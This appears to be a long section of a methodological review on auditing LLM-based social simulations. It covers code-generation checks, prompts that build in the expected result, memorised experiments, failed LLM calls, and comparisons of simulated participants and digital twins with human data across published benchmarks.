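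The structural check finds dead ends, but a platform missing from the graph entirely doesn't create one. The semantic check would catch a graph in which voters never adjust their preferences, since the protocol requires them to. It would not catch the missing platform, because the platform is already missing from the protocol. The code check can find a variable without a starting value or an event carrying the wrong type of data. It would not flag a correctly computed variance, even if the preregistered plan called for the distance between the camps' averages.

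A better LLM could improve the second and third checks without closing this gap. Adding the typed sentence to the comparison would help, but someone would still have to judge whether news choice is a fair stand-in for social media. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly argues that replication in social science requires expert judgement that no automated test fully captures.

### How good the generated designs and code are

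Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper reports average ratings for all 50 scenarios when GPT-4o wrote the code, but it doesn't name the raters. Their 2026 paper reports similar scores and attributes them to three domain experts. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o also scored designs that the AI Social Researcher had produced for eight topics.

| Object of the rating | Average out of 5 | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour graphs, 50 scenarios | 4.82 | Three domain experts, according to the 2026 paper |
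| Code, 50 scenarios | 4.20 | The same |
| Designs: feasibility, 8 scenarios | 4.88 | GPT-4o |
| Designs: relevance to the topic | 4.25 | GPT-4o |
| Designs: research value | 4.00 | GPT-4o |
| Designs: fidelity to social phenomena | 3.38 | GPT-4o |

On the code scale behind the 4.20, a 4 means that the program runs smoothly but requires minor manual adjustments, and only a 5 means that it needs none. The graph and code scales also measure agreement with the scenario or its workflow, so a simulation can score perfectly on both even if its scenario no longer addresses the research question. In politics, for example, the graphs averaged a perfect 5.00 and the code 4.33, the joint highest of the eight fields, yet the one design that GPT-4o scored received 3 for relevance, the lowest of the eight. These design scores are rough because they come from one design per field and one LLM judge, but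 the gap between feasibility and fidelity is at least consistent, in that no design scored higher on fidelity than on feasibility.

Most of the faults in the code were logical errors. The two papers list missing starting values, wrong assignments, faulty reading of text, and mismatches between an instruction and the action it should produce. Syntax errors and fragile code were much rarer. Wang and colleagues expect standard debugging tools to catch most logical errors. That seems right for a missing starting value but doubtful for a mismatch between instruction and action, because the program may give a participant one instruction and record something else without crashing.

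The S-Researcher team also removed one component at a time. Without the check on the graph, graph ratings fell by 27.1%. Code ratings fell by 35.8% without the behaviour graph and by 22.4% without the repair step. The intermediate steps therefore improve the program considerably, although each could also change the research question.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, a benchmark of 193 simulation tasks. Each program can earn up to 100 points for validity (it runs, respects the task's constraints and produces the required output) and up to 100 for correctness. An LLM judges correctness from the program's fidelity to the task, its code quality and the plausibility of its results. Two experts scored 59 runs without seeing the LLM's marks, and the agreement was strong (0.87, where 1 is perfect).

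With GPT-5.5 writing the simulators, YuLan-OneSim scored 148.94 out of 200, and ABSClaw, the system built by He and colleagues, scored 168.59. In ABSClaw, the LLM assembles the simulation from 26 fixed operations, such as creating a participant, sending a message or recording a measure, rather than writing the whole program freely. The next table compares correctness under the two approaches.

| LLM that wrote the simulator | Correctness, free code | Correctness, fixed operations |
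|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.6 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 36.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.7 | 59.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.1 | 55.8 |

Newer models still have the problem, although fixed operations help all five models. The choice of LLM matters most when the request is short. On the 63 tasks of 13 to 20 words, Haiku scored 21.7 out of 200 with free code and Opus scored 144.8. With fixed operations, they scored 140.2 and 148.7.

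He and colleagues designed both the winning system and the benchmark, so the result calls for some caution. Scoring results for plausibility is also a problem for research, because a correct simulation can have a surprising outcome. Fixed operations make the system more reliable, but they don't ensure that it measures the right construct, since the same operation can compute either a variance or a distance between camps.

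### Prompts that dictate the result

Some faults, such as a prompt that contains the finding, cause no error message, and the run still ends with a normal-looking report. In a published simulation of fake news, the prompt told participants that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should do the same. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that in a rerun without that instruction, the share of participants who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%.

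PIMMUR stands for six conditions that a simulated society should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about people: varied *profiles*, real *interaction*, *memory*, *minimal control* by the prompt, *unawareness* of the hypothesis, and *realism*, meaning comparison with human data, not only with a theory. The September 2026 version of the PIMMUR paper covers 576 studies from 350 papers, and 91.1% of them failed at least one condition. Most had profiles, interaction and memory, but fewer than half met each of the other three conditions.

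Six LLMs judged whether the prompts in these studies steered participants towards the expected behaviour, and on average they flagged 50.6%. This figure is a rough estimate, because GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%, and the LLMs' average agreement with human judges on 33 simulations was only 0.49. The LLMs often flagged personality profiles that the human experts considered legitimate.

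In YuLan-OneSim, an expected result can easily get into the participants' prompts. An LLM receives the scenario description, then writes both the code for each action and the participant's prompt for it. The description of the selective exposure scenario already states that exposure leads to polarisation. Another ready-made scenario is meant to demonstrate how people promote healthy habits by returning favours. An auditor can tell whether the LLM repeats such a premise to the participants only by reading the final prompts.

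An auditor can delete each sentence that tells participants how to behave, and rerun the simulation. If the simulation still works but the effect disappears, the sentence produced the effect. A second run with the instruction reversed shows how far the wording can push the outcome. Assigning a disposition is acceptable when the study is about people who have it. For example, participants can be made selfish if the research question is how selfish people share a common fund, but not if it is whether people are selfish.

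### Participants that recognise the experiment

A neutral prompt may still describe an experiment that the LLM knows from its training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent LLMs the instructions from each study and asked them to name the phenomenon and the expected outcome. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases, including about 84% for classic games of cooperation and bargaining and about 63% for studies of polarisation and echo chambers. An earlier pilot with older LLMs found a rate of 50.8%. The paper attributes the rise to more capable models, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the difference may come from the choice of studies.

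Simulated participants may recognise an experiment when asked about it without acting on that knowledge. The best evidence that it changes their behaviour comes from a rerun of a study on balance theory, which predicts, for example, that the enemy of my enemy becomes my friend. The original prompts listed who was friends with whom, and participants often cited the theory in their reasoning before choosing. The redesigned version made participants work out the relationships from conversation, gave them varied profiles, and used prompts that no longer revealed the theory. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Conversation alone made almost no difference; the drop came only when all three changes were combined.

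This doesn't show that the second version is closer to human behaviour, since guessing relationships from conversation is also a harder task. Not every result disappeared after the redesign. In another of the five reruns, on how social networks grow, a few participants still gathered a large share of the friendships.

An auditor can run the recognition test in minutes. The auditor gives a fresh session of the same LLM the full prompt, without the study's title, and asks what the experiment is about and what result the researcher expects. If the LLM answers correctly, the auditor then runs a disguised version of the experiment, with a new cover story and indirect questions ("write about your opinion of the others"), and compares the results. Searching the saved reasoning for names of theories can also help, though a participant may act on a theory without naming it. *The PIMMUR Principles*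 suggests a more radical remedy, using LLMs trained only on historical texts that contain nothing about later experiments.

### Failed calls that look like inaction

Every simulated response requires a call to an LLM, and some calls fail. The server may time out, or the reply may be unreadable. If the program then records "no action", the failure looks the same in the data as a user who scrolled past.

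In the simplest case, calls fail at random and each failure leaves an opinion unchanged. With a failure rate *f*, the program records

recorded effect = (1 − *f*) × true effect

If popularity ranking really pushes the camps 0.24 points further apart and 20% of calls fail, the recorded effect is 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.19 points. That is below the 0.2-point minimum in the example plan for the feed study, so the failures alone could change the study's conclusion. In a network, the error can be larger or smaller, because a silent participant also gives the others nothing to read. The problem is worse when failure rates differ between the feeds. If popular posts are longer and cause more timeouts, the two feeds will appear to produce different behaviour even if participants react to both in the same way.

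Bin Tareaf's program stops a run when too many calls in a batch fail, instead of filling the gaps with empty actions. Otherwise, a badly configured server could produce a full set of results made up only of empty actions. Bin Tareaf also excluded the data from one LLM because server errors might have affected it. Downes and colleagues recommend that every study report how it reads replies, how often it retries, what fallback it uses after the last failure, and how many calls fail. In their letter game, fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable, and changing the fallback made no difference.

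Failed LLM calls tend to show up as inactivity that starts suddenly, affects many participants at once or comes with empty response text. The auditor should use the raw replies to count failed calls separately for each experimental group. The auditor can also disconnect the LLM on purpose to check that the program stops, rather than continuing and reporting that the simulated society was unusually calm.

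### FSTS and automated review of the design

*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FSTS, a system meant to improve a simulation's design before it runs. The paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026 (Guo and colleagues, 2026). A "Screenwriter" LLM drafts several scripts, each with a goal, influencing factors, outcome measures, experimental settings and a storyline. "Director" LLMs review the parts in order and send faulty ones back. A committee of three LLMs then scores the candidates and compares the best four in pairs, showing each pair in both orders because LLM judges can favour whichever option comes first. An "Actor Factory" creates the participants.

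Making the factors and outcomes explicit helps an auditor compare them with the research question. There is also some human support for the selection step. Fifty scientists, half of them sociologists and half computer scientists, chose the best script from each of 50 sets, and overall agreement between people and LLMs was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, people and LLMs could agree on the best of ten candidate scripts even if none of them were good.

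Guo and colleagues report that review by the Directors raised the proportion of high-quality scripts from 43.3% to 96.7%, while the time per script rose from 5 to 102 minutes. They count a script as high-quality if its file format is correct and all five parts are present, so a script about the wrong question can still qualify.

The main test was a simulation of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which ended, as in history, peacefully but with tense relations. This is a problematic validation because some of the agreement with history is built in. Any LLM will have been trained on accounts of how the crisis ended, and the system injects a "correction event" when a run departs from the storyline. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. One automatic measure gave the participants' decisions 53.50 for similarity to the historical ones, but it still gave 50.88 when Guo and colleagues forced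 the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line and the crisis ended in limited fighting.

### Translating the program back

The most direct way to find a translation error is to reverse the translation. The auditor removes the scenario's name and the comments in the code, and replaces telling variable names such as "polarization_index", because these describe what the programmer intended. The auditor then gives someone who hasn't seen the research question the code, the data and the prompts exactly as the LLM receives them, with profiles filled in. That person writes down in plain words who acts, what each actor knows, what they can do, what changes their opinions and which number comes out at the end.

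For the selective exposure example, the back-translation might read, "A hundred voters each choose a news outlet, read it and revise a political score. The program reports how spread out the scores are." A second person compares this with the typed sentence and the preregistered estimand, checking the construct, measure, actors and rules one by one. Social media and the comparison between two feeds are missing from the description. An LLM can draft the back-translation, but it may fill gaps with the familiar story, as the original LLM did, so a person should check the draft against the code.

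A back-translation shows what the program is meant to compute, and running the program on cases with known answers tests whether it does. The cases below suit the feed study and give opinions on its seven-point scale.

| Case | Correct result | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Enter opinions by hand: one camp at 3, an equally large camp at 5 | A distance of 2 | The code computes something else; a variance would be 1 |
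| Give both groups the same feed | A difference close to 0 | The groups differ in some unplanned way |
| Replace the LLM with the rule "move halfway to the average post you see", and show only posts from the user's own camp | The distance stays at 2 | Posts reach the wrong users |
| Use the same rule, but show only posts from the other camp | The distance is 0 after one round | Posts don't arrive, or opinions don't update |
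| Disconnect the LLM | The run stops | The program records failed calls as inaction |

The second case requires several runs, since chance alone will produce small differences. Bin Tareaf ran a version of this check by accident, because three experiments included the same condition. Average opinion variance in that condition differed by at most 0.052 between experiments, far less than the 0.47 change that came with greater agreeableness.

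## Comparing simulated participants with people

Known-answer tests show whether a program handles responses correctly, but not whether the responses resemble those of people. To check that, an auditor needs human reference data and must choose whether to compare the direction of an effect, its size, the average answer, the spread of answers, differences between subgroups, or individuals' answers. Simulated participants can match people on any one of these and differ from them on the others.

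### How a matching average can mislead

Suppose eight people rate their support for a policy from 1 to 7. An LLM then receives a description of each person and answers in their place. The numbers are invented.

| | Four younger people | Four older people |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| The LLM's answers for them | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 4, 3, 5, 4 |

Both sets of answers average exactly 4, but the simulation doesn't reproduce how people differ. The younger people are 4 points more supportive than the older ones, while their simulated counterparts show no age difference. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2.121 for the people and 0.707 for the simulation. The correlation between people's answers and their counterparts' answers is zero, so the LLM's answers don't help to tell supporters from opponents.

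The missing spread also distorts effects. Suppose a persuasive message raises average support by half a point in both samples. Researchers usually report such an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

people: 0.5 ÷ 2.121 = 0.24

simulation: 0.5 ÷ 0.707 = 0.71

The simulation reproduces the raw effect exactly, but its standardised effect is three times too large. With 50 participants in each group, the test statistic *z* is *d* ÷ √(2/50), which gives 1.18 for the people and 3.54 for the simulation. The same half-point difference is therefore not significant in people but highly significant in the simulation.

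This matters a great deal for a study of polarisation, which measures the gap between groups or the spread of opinions. If an LLM places almost all simulated participants near the middle, there are few opposing groups for a ranked feed to push further apart.

### Published experiments rerun on GPT-4

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, used GPT-4 to rerun the 154 text-based experiments in 50 articles from five psychology and management journals. Each prompt told GPT-4 to imagine being a participant, then gave it the original scenario and questions, though the team had to adapt these in about a third of cases. The team made the simulated samples one and a half times the size of the human ones and repeated the original statistical tests.

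| Comparison with the human results | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Significant main effects reproduced in the same direction | 76.0% (317 of 417) |
| Significant interactions reproduced (one cause changes the effect of another) | 47.0% (39 of 83) |
| Null effects that came out significant | 71.6% |
| Simulated confidence intervals that contained the original effect size | 19.4% |
| Average effect size relative to the human one | 1.43 times |

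The rates that Hullman and colleagues cite, up to 81% for main effects and up to 83% for null effects, come from the final version of the study, which used more than one LLM.

Suppose a researcher has 200 hypotheses, half of them true. At the rates in the first and third rows of the table, GPT-4 would give a significant result for 76 of the true ones and about 72 of the false ones. A hypothesis that passed the simulation would then have a 76 ÷ 148 = 51% chance of being true, compared with 50% before the simulation. This calculation somewhat understates GPT-4's accuracy because, as Cui and colleagues also note, a null result in a small human study may mean that the study missed a real effect. But missed effects would have to account for most of the 71.6%, and the narrow spread of simulated answers seems a more likely explanation.

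Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by comparing the sizes of effects instead of their significance. Their archive held 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each version of the materials, then computed the effects from its answers. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, compared with only about 0.5 for Cui and colleagues' experiments.

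GPT-4 also overestimated the effects in Hewitt's archive. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because it would be 1 even if every simulated effect were exactly double the human one. A high correlation therefore supports using a simulation to choose which of several messages to test first, but not to forecast how many people the chosen message will persuade. In a second archive, of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

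GPT-4 was released in 2023, so these results are out of date. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models from the same period on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, so its results are also out of date. The smallest Qwen model reproduced three of the nine experiments, and the largest reproduced seven. Nearly every model failed to reproduce at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting times affect purchases.

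### HumanStudy-Bench and its two scores

HumanStudy-Bench is a platform that rebuilds published experiments, including their instructions, conditions and statistical tests, so that anyone can run them on a new model. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) used it to test ten LLMs on 12 studies, including classic work on framing, trust games and first impressions. The scores are based on 45 hypotheses, each supported by later human research.

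The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about an effect. Simply comparing "significant" with "not significant" would treat *p* = 0.049 and *p* = 0.051 as opposites. PAS instead converts each result into a probability that the effect exists, written *h* for the human data and *s* for the simulated data. The score is the probability that the two conclusions agree:

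PAS = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *s*)

In a study of false consensus, the tendency to think that most people share one's own choices, the human evidence is so strong that *h* is practically 1. If a simulation finds only a weak, non-significant effect, with *s* = 0.13, then PAS is 1 × 0.13 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.13. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the team's other paper on the platform, gives 0.20 for this example, but that doesn't follow from its formula. For hypotheses with a direction, the score uses three possibilities (positive, negative and no effect), so a strong effect in the wrong direction scores close to zero.

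The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) measures how closely simulated effect sizes match human ones. It is the correlation between the two sets of effect sizes, multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when their averages or spreads differ. If three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a simulation doubles each of them, the correlation is 1 but the factor is 0.36, so ECS is 0.36.

Liu and colleagues ran each LLM in four ways: with no role, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with demographic details, and with a full life story. The highest average PAS was 0.589, from GPT-5 Nano with life stories. This is modest, since a simulation that produced no evidence either way would score 0.5 with two possibilities and 0.33 with three. Of the individual tests, 25% scored above 0.9 and 31% scored below 0.1, so a simulated participant that behaves convincingly in one experiment may be badly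 wrong in the next.

Effect sizes matched worse, with a best ECS of 0.292. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Where the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size, so roughly a quarter of the simulated effects had both the right direction and a size within a factor of two. In the framing study, people switched between a safe and a risky option depending on whether the question mentioned gains or losses, but the LLMs often chose the safe option both times. In a study of campus drinking, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with drinking than themselves, while the typical simulated gap was 0.63 points.

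Human data are noisy too, so even a perfect simulation would not reach an ECS of 1. *HumanStudy-Bench* puts the ceiling at about 0.928 and reports a best ECS of 0.265, but it averages the scores differently, so its figures aren't interchangeable with those above. The ceiling accounts for chance variation in the human samples but is calculated as if the original published effects were correct, and some of them probably aren't. The original framing effect was 1.05, while a later meta-analysis cited by Liu and colleagues put it at 0.31 on a similar scale. A simulation that matched the later, better estimate would lose points. This weakens ECS as a measure of human likeness, but it doesn't explain the effects that were missing or reversed.

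All ten LLMs are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, so stronger models may score higher. Among these ten, greater size alone did not reliably raise scores.

### Digital twins and individual answers

A digital twin is a simulated participant built from one real person's data, such as an interview or earlier survey answers. This is the most demanding use of the method because the LLM has to reproduce that person's answers, not just those of a typical group member.

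In early studies, twins appeared to match people's survey answers closely. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) recounts that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins from long interviews and reported a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on a general social survey. Normalised accuracy is a twin's accuracy divided by how well people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey. Twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans, scored 0.88. Their raw accuracy was 0.72, which implies that people matched themselves at about 0.82.

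Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the Twin-2K-500 twins on new questions. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They invited the original participants back for 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the response scale.

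| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, and random answers instead of an LLM | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers reach. In the invented example with eight people, the average error is 2 points on a scale with a range of 6, so the accuracy is 67% even though the correlation is zero. Answering 4 for everybody would give the same accuracy. The 500 answers improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins captured about 4% of the variation between people (0.197 squared is 0.04). Their averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

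The results differ from those of the earlier studies partly because the researchers computed the correlation differently. Park and colleagues correlated each twin's answers with its person's answers across many questions. That correlation can be high even when a twin is compared with the wrong person, because there are statements nearly everybody agrees with and others nearly everybody rejects. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, one question at a time, which shows whether the twins' answers predict who is more likely to buy a product or vote for a candidate. An auditor should check which method produced any correlation reported for digital twins.

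Newer models haven't solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but GPT-4.1 at its least random setting still had the highest correlation, 0.232. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data from a Dutch panel that surveys the same households every year. For each task, the models received 500 people's answers from before 2023 and predicted the same people's later answers. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers when it had no personal information and 53% when it had a profile and the person's most relevant earlier answers. The best result from any model was 54%.

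The same information helped much more with the overall distribution of answers to each question. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, GPT-5.4's distance from the human distribution fell from 0.530 to 0.306. But when Jia and colleagues sorted respondents into types by their whole pattern of answers, the simulated types bore almost no relation to the human ones. A market researcher could therefore estimate fairly well how a panel divides on one question and still identify customer segments that don't exist.

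### Suspected causes

LLMs learn from text about people, including social science findings, so a simulated participant may reproduce a published result because that result was in the LLM's training text. Developers then train LLMs to give answers that human raters prefer. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of the failures to this later training. The training favours helpful and socially desirable answers, and pooling the raters' judgements favours whatever the majority likes. The paper also cites evidence that it reduces the variety of what an LLM writes.

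The twins fit this account. Their answers correlated less with people's when a question had a socially desirable answer, and they were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted. They also answered factual questions too well, often perfectly. Cui and colleagues likewise suspect that training models to give acceptable answers explains why studies on sensitive topics were harder to reproduce. The share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for topics such as race and gender.

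This training may also have benefits. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* credits instruction tuning, which also draws on human preferences, with helping models reproduce the outcomes of hypothesis tests. The same training may help models predict the direction of an effect while making the spread of their responses less accurate.

LLMs flatten groups when they fill in a demographic label with a stereotype. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Angelina Wang and colleagues asked LLMs to write as members of different groups. The answers tended to resemble what outsiders think of a group more than what its members say about themselves. Rich personal data don't necessarily prevent this. The answers of Peng and colleagues' full twins were closer to those of twins given only demographic facts than to those of the actual people, with average differences of 0.132 and 0.252 on a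 scale from 0 to 1.

The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Jia and colleagues found little difference by gender, age or household stage. These results are compatible because the two teams looked mostly at different characteristics. A finding of equal accuracy across groups therefore applies only to the groups that were compared.

The most consistent finding is that simulated participants' answers vary too little. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The randomness of the LLM's output is one of the settings an audit has to vary. Increasing it may widen the distribution of answers, but random noise doesn't reproduce the differences between people.

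Retraining on human data can help. Ye, Huo and colleagues trained a model called Chiron partly on simulated respondents built to match the averages and spreads in published experiments. Across 25 effects from eight studies not used in its training, Chiron missed the human value of Cohen's *d* by 0.22 on average, while leading general-purpose LLMs missed it by 1.25 to 3.90. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large, so the general-purpose LLMs' errors are too large for their effect sizes to be useful. Chiron's average error is much smaller but still about the size of a small effect, and the test experiments came from the same journals as those in its training. In Peng and colleagues' tests, however, Centaur, another model trained on human behaviour, made worse digital twins than GPT-4.1.

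### Testing for memorised findings

Cui and colleagues checked for memorisation by asking GPT-4 for details of several of their articles. When it couldn't supply them, they concluded that the articles were not in its training data. This is weak evidence, because an LLM can learn that people tend to stick with a default option without being able to cite any particular paper. The recognition test described earlier is stricter, because the LLM only has to predict the result.

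A better approach is to use studies whose results nobody had published or posted when the model's training data ended. The auditor should confirm that date, switch off web search, and compare accuracy on these studies with accuracy on older ones. Hewitt and colleagues' archive allowed this comparison, and the correlation remained high for the unpublished studies. That is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply reproducing results from its training data. The evidence would be weaker if the new studies repeated familiar effects, so the auditor should choose some whose outcomes aren't obvious from the existing literature. Few researchers do any of this. Of 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only Hewitt's compared LLM and human predictions for novel scenarios.

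The auditor can also alter the materials to check whether the LLMs are recalling published results. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment and none in a newly designed one, which suggests that the twins had learned the classic result. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, by contrast, paraphrasing and anonymising the tasks changed PAS by at most 5.2 percentage points. The LLMs recognised most of the studies but still failed to reproduce them, and they scored lowest on the famous strategic games. Liu and colleagues conclude that memorisation does not threaten their results. That seems right for their main finding, that the LLMs do badly, but a low average can still include a few successes that come from memory.

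Paraphrasing also leaves the logic of an experiment intact, so an LLM may still recognise it. A more revealing test changes the materials so that the textbook answer becomes wrong. In the best-known framing problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People mostly prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. The auditor could change the certain programme so that it saves 500. The gamble is then clearly worse, and most people should reject it under either wording. An LLM that still switches to the gamble when the question mentions deaths is probably reproducing the textbook result. A small human sample can confirm how people respond to the new version.

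### Weaker forms of validation

Many studies offer weaker evidence than a comparison with human data on the feature that matters. Most often, they rely on plausibility: experts judge that the answers look right, or raters fail to tell them from human ones. These checks consider answers one at a time, so they would miss the failure in the invented example, where a real person might give any one of the LLM's eight answers and the problem is visible only in the whole set. Some researchers also ask simulated participants to explain their choices and treat sensible explanations as support. Hullman and colleagues warn that such explanations can leave out parts of the prompt that affected the answer.

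Agreement with theory is another substitute for comparison with people. Wang and colleagues include "social theory verification" among their tests of YuLan-OneSim's reliability, alongside fitting real-world data. But people often depart from theory, and LLMs tend to follow it more closely than people do. Peng and colleagues' twins did not show two well-known irrational patterns in how people choose between products, so their agreement with rational choice theory was a sign that they did not match people. The standard can also be so flexible that any result passes. Hullman and colleagues describe a consumer demand study in which Brand and colleagues took it as a good sign that simulated demand fell as prices rose, as theory predicts, and also that it did not always fall.

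Matching the distribution of answers to one question is a stronger test, because it uses human data and covers the spread as well as the average. But it doesn't check who gave which answer. If the LLM swapped the answers of older and younger people, the overall distribution would still match perfectly, but the difference between the age groups would have the wrong sign. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar point about personality questionnaires, where a low average error often meant only that the LLM had stayed close to a typical person's scores.

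The weakest evidence is a rating from another LLM. YuLan-OneSim uses such ratings to report gains of 27.4% and 19.8% from its feedback mechanism. If LLM judges favour articulate and consistent answers, retraining on rewritten responses will raise the scores but make the participants less like people, by removing the careless, curt and contradictory answers that real people often give.

An auditor can check the judge by mixing real human answers with the simulated ones, without labels. If the judge scores the human answers lower than the retrained model's, its scores measure something other than resemblance to people. To check the retraining, the auditor needs human answers to the same situations, and those answers must not have been used in the retraining. The auditor can then compare the model's spread of answers, subgroup differences and effect sizes with the human values, before and after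 retraining.

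## Varying the model, the prompts and the design

A simulation's match with human data holds only for the configuration that produced it, which is one of many that could be defended equally well. Another researcher could have picked a different model, written the profiles as a list instead of a paragraph, or let participants remember four rounds instead of two, and might have got a different answer.

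### Why more random seeds don't settle it

Researchers often show uncertainty by repeating a simulation with new random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so a new seed changes things like who is active in a round, but not the model, the prompts or the design.

An invented example shows how much this can miss. Suppose cooperation varies between runs of one configuration with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while the averages of different defensible configurations vary with a standard deviation of 20. Someone who runs one configuration 30 times will report a standard error of

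10 ÷ √30 = 1.8 points.

But if the question is what defensible configurations show on average, the standard error is

√(20² + 10²/30) = 20.1 points,

and even a million seeds would not bring it below 20. Spreading the same 30 runs over ten configurations, with three runs each, reduces it to √(20²/10 + 10²/30) = 6.6 points. The formula treats configurations as random draws, which they rarely are, so it is only a rough guide.

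Results can vary very little from seed to seed. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares ways of signalling a user's race to an LLM, such as a name or an earlier conversation. The ratio of outcomes for Black and White users had a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.002 in one model and 0.015 in another. The conclusions about bias depended on which cue was used, but new seeds changed none of the comparisons between cues.

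How much the results vary with the model, the prompt and repeated sampling depends on the outcome being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 41% of the variation in the originality of LLMs' ideas to the model, 36% to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For the number of ideas, the shares were 51%, 4% and 34%. These were creative tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to social simulations.

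A fixed seed does not make a run fully repeatable either. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the seed controls the simulation's own random events but not the sampling on the LLM provider's server, where replies can vary even when the temperature (how randomly the LLM picks its words) is set to zero.

### 252 ways to simulate the same 85 people

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much results differ between defensible configurations. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one measuring belief in a just world (the idea that people get what they deserve) and the other measuring the difference between their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

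Cummins tested nine models, each at two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures, for a total of 28 model settings. The prompt contained no demographic information, only age and gender, or an extensive profile. The LLM received the questions all at once, one scale at a time, or one by one. This made 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, and Cummins used each one to simulate all 85 people.

| Criterion | Human benchmark | Results across configurations |
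|---|---|---|
| Ranking people on belief in a just world (correlation with their real scores) | 1 would be perfect | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking people on gut feelings | 1 would be perfect | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from the human distribution, just world | 0.05 between random halves of the human sample | 0.19 on average |
| Distance from the human distribution, gut feelings | 0.03 between random halves | 0.07 on average |
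| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

A researcher could therefore have reported a strong positive relationship between the scales, no relationship, or a negative one. The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Random sampling doesn't explain the overall spread, because the 31 usable configurations at temperature zero also ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

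Configurations that did well on one criterion did not necessarily do well on the others. Those that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to have slightly larger errors in the correlation between the scales. How closely a configuration matched the distribution of one scale was not significantly related to how closely it matched the distribution of the other.

With only 85 people, the human benchmark is noisy too. Cummins repeatedly split the human sample in half, and the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated estimates were off by 0.26, which is only slightly worse, but mainly because a sample of 42 people gives such an imprecise estimate of a correlation. The configuration that beat the human benchmark most often received no demographic information, so it had no basis for simulating these particular people.

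Choosing the configuration that best matches a small human sample doesn't solve the problem either. Cummins picked the configuration whose result was closest to the human result in half of the participants (0.169, compared with 0.165 for the humans). In the other half, the same configuration produced −0.02, compared with 0.357 for the humans.

### Sixty-six versions of a published study

Cummins then returned to a widely cited 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to reproduce the relationships among answers to an American election survey. For each respondent, the LLM predicts one answer from the others. The analyst computes how strongly each pair of items is associated, once with the human answers and once with the predictions, and correlates the two sets of associations. In Argyle and colleagues' original data, this correlation is 0.72.

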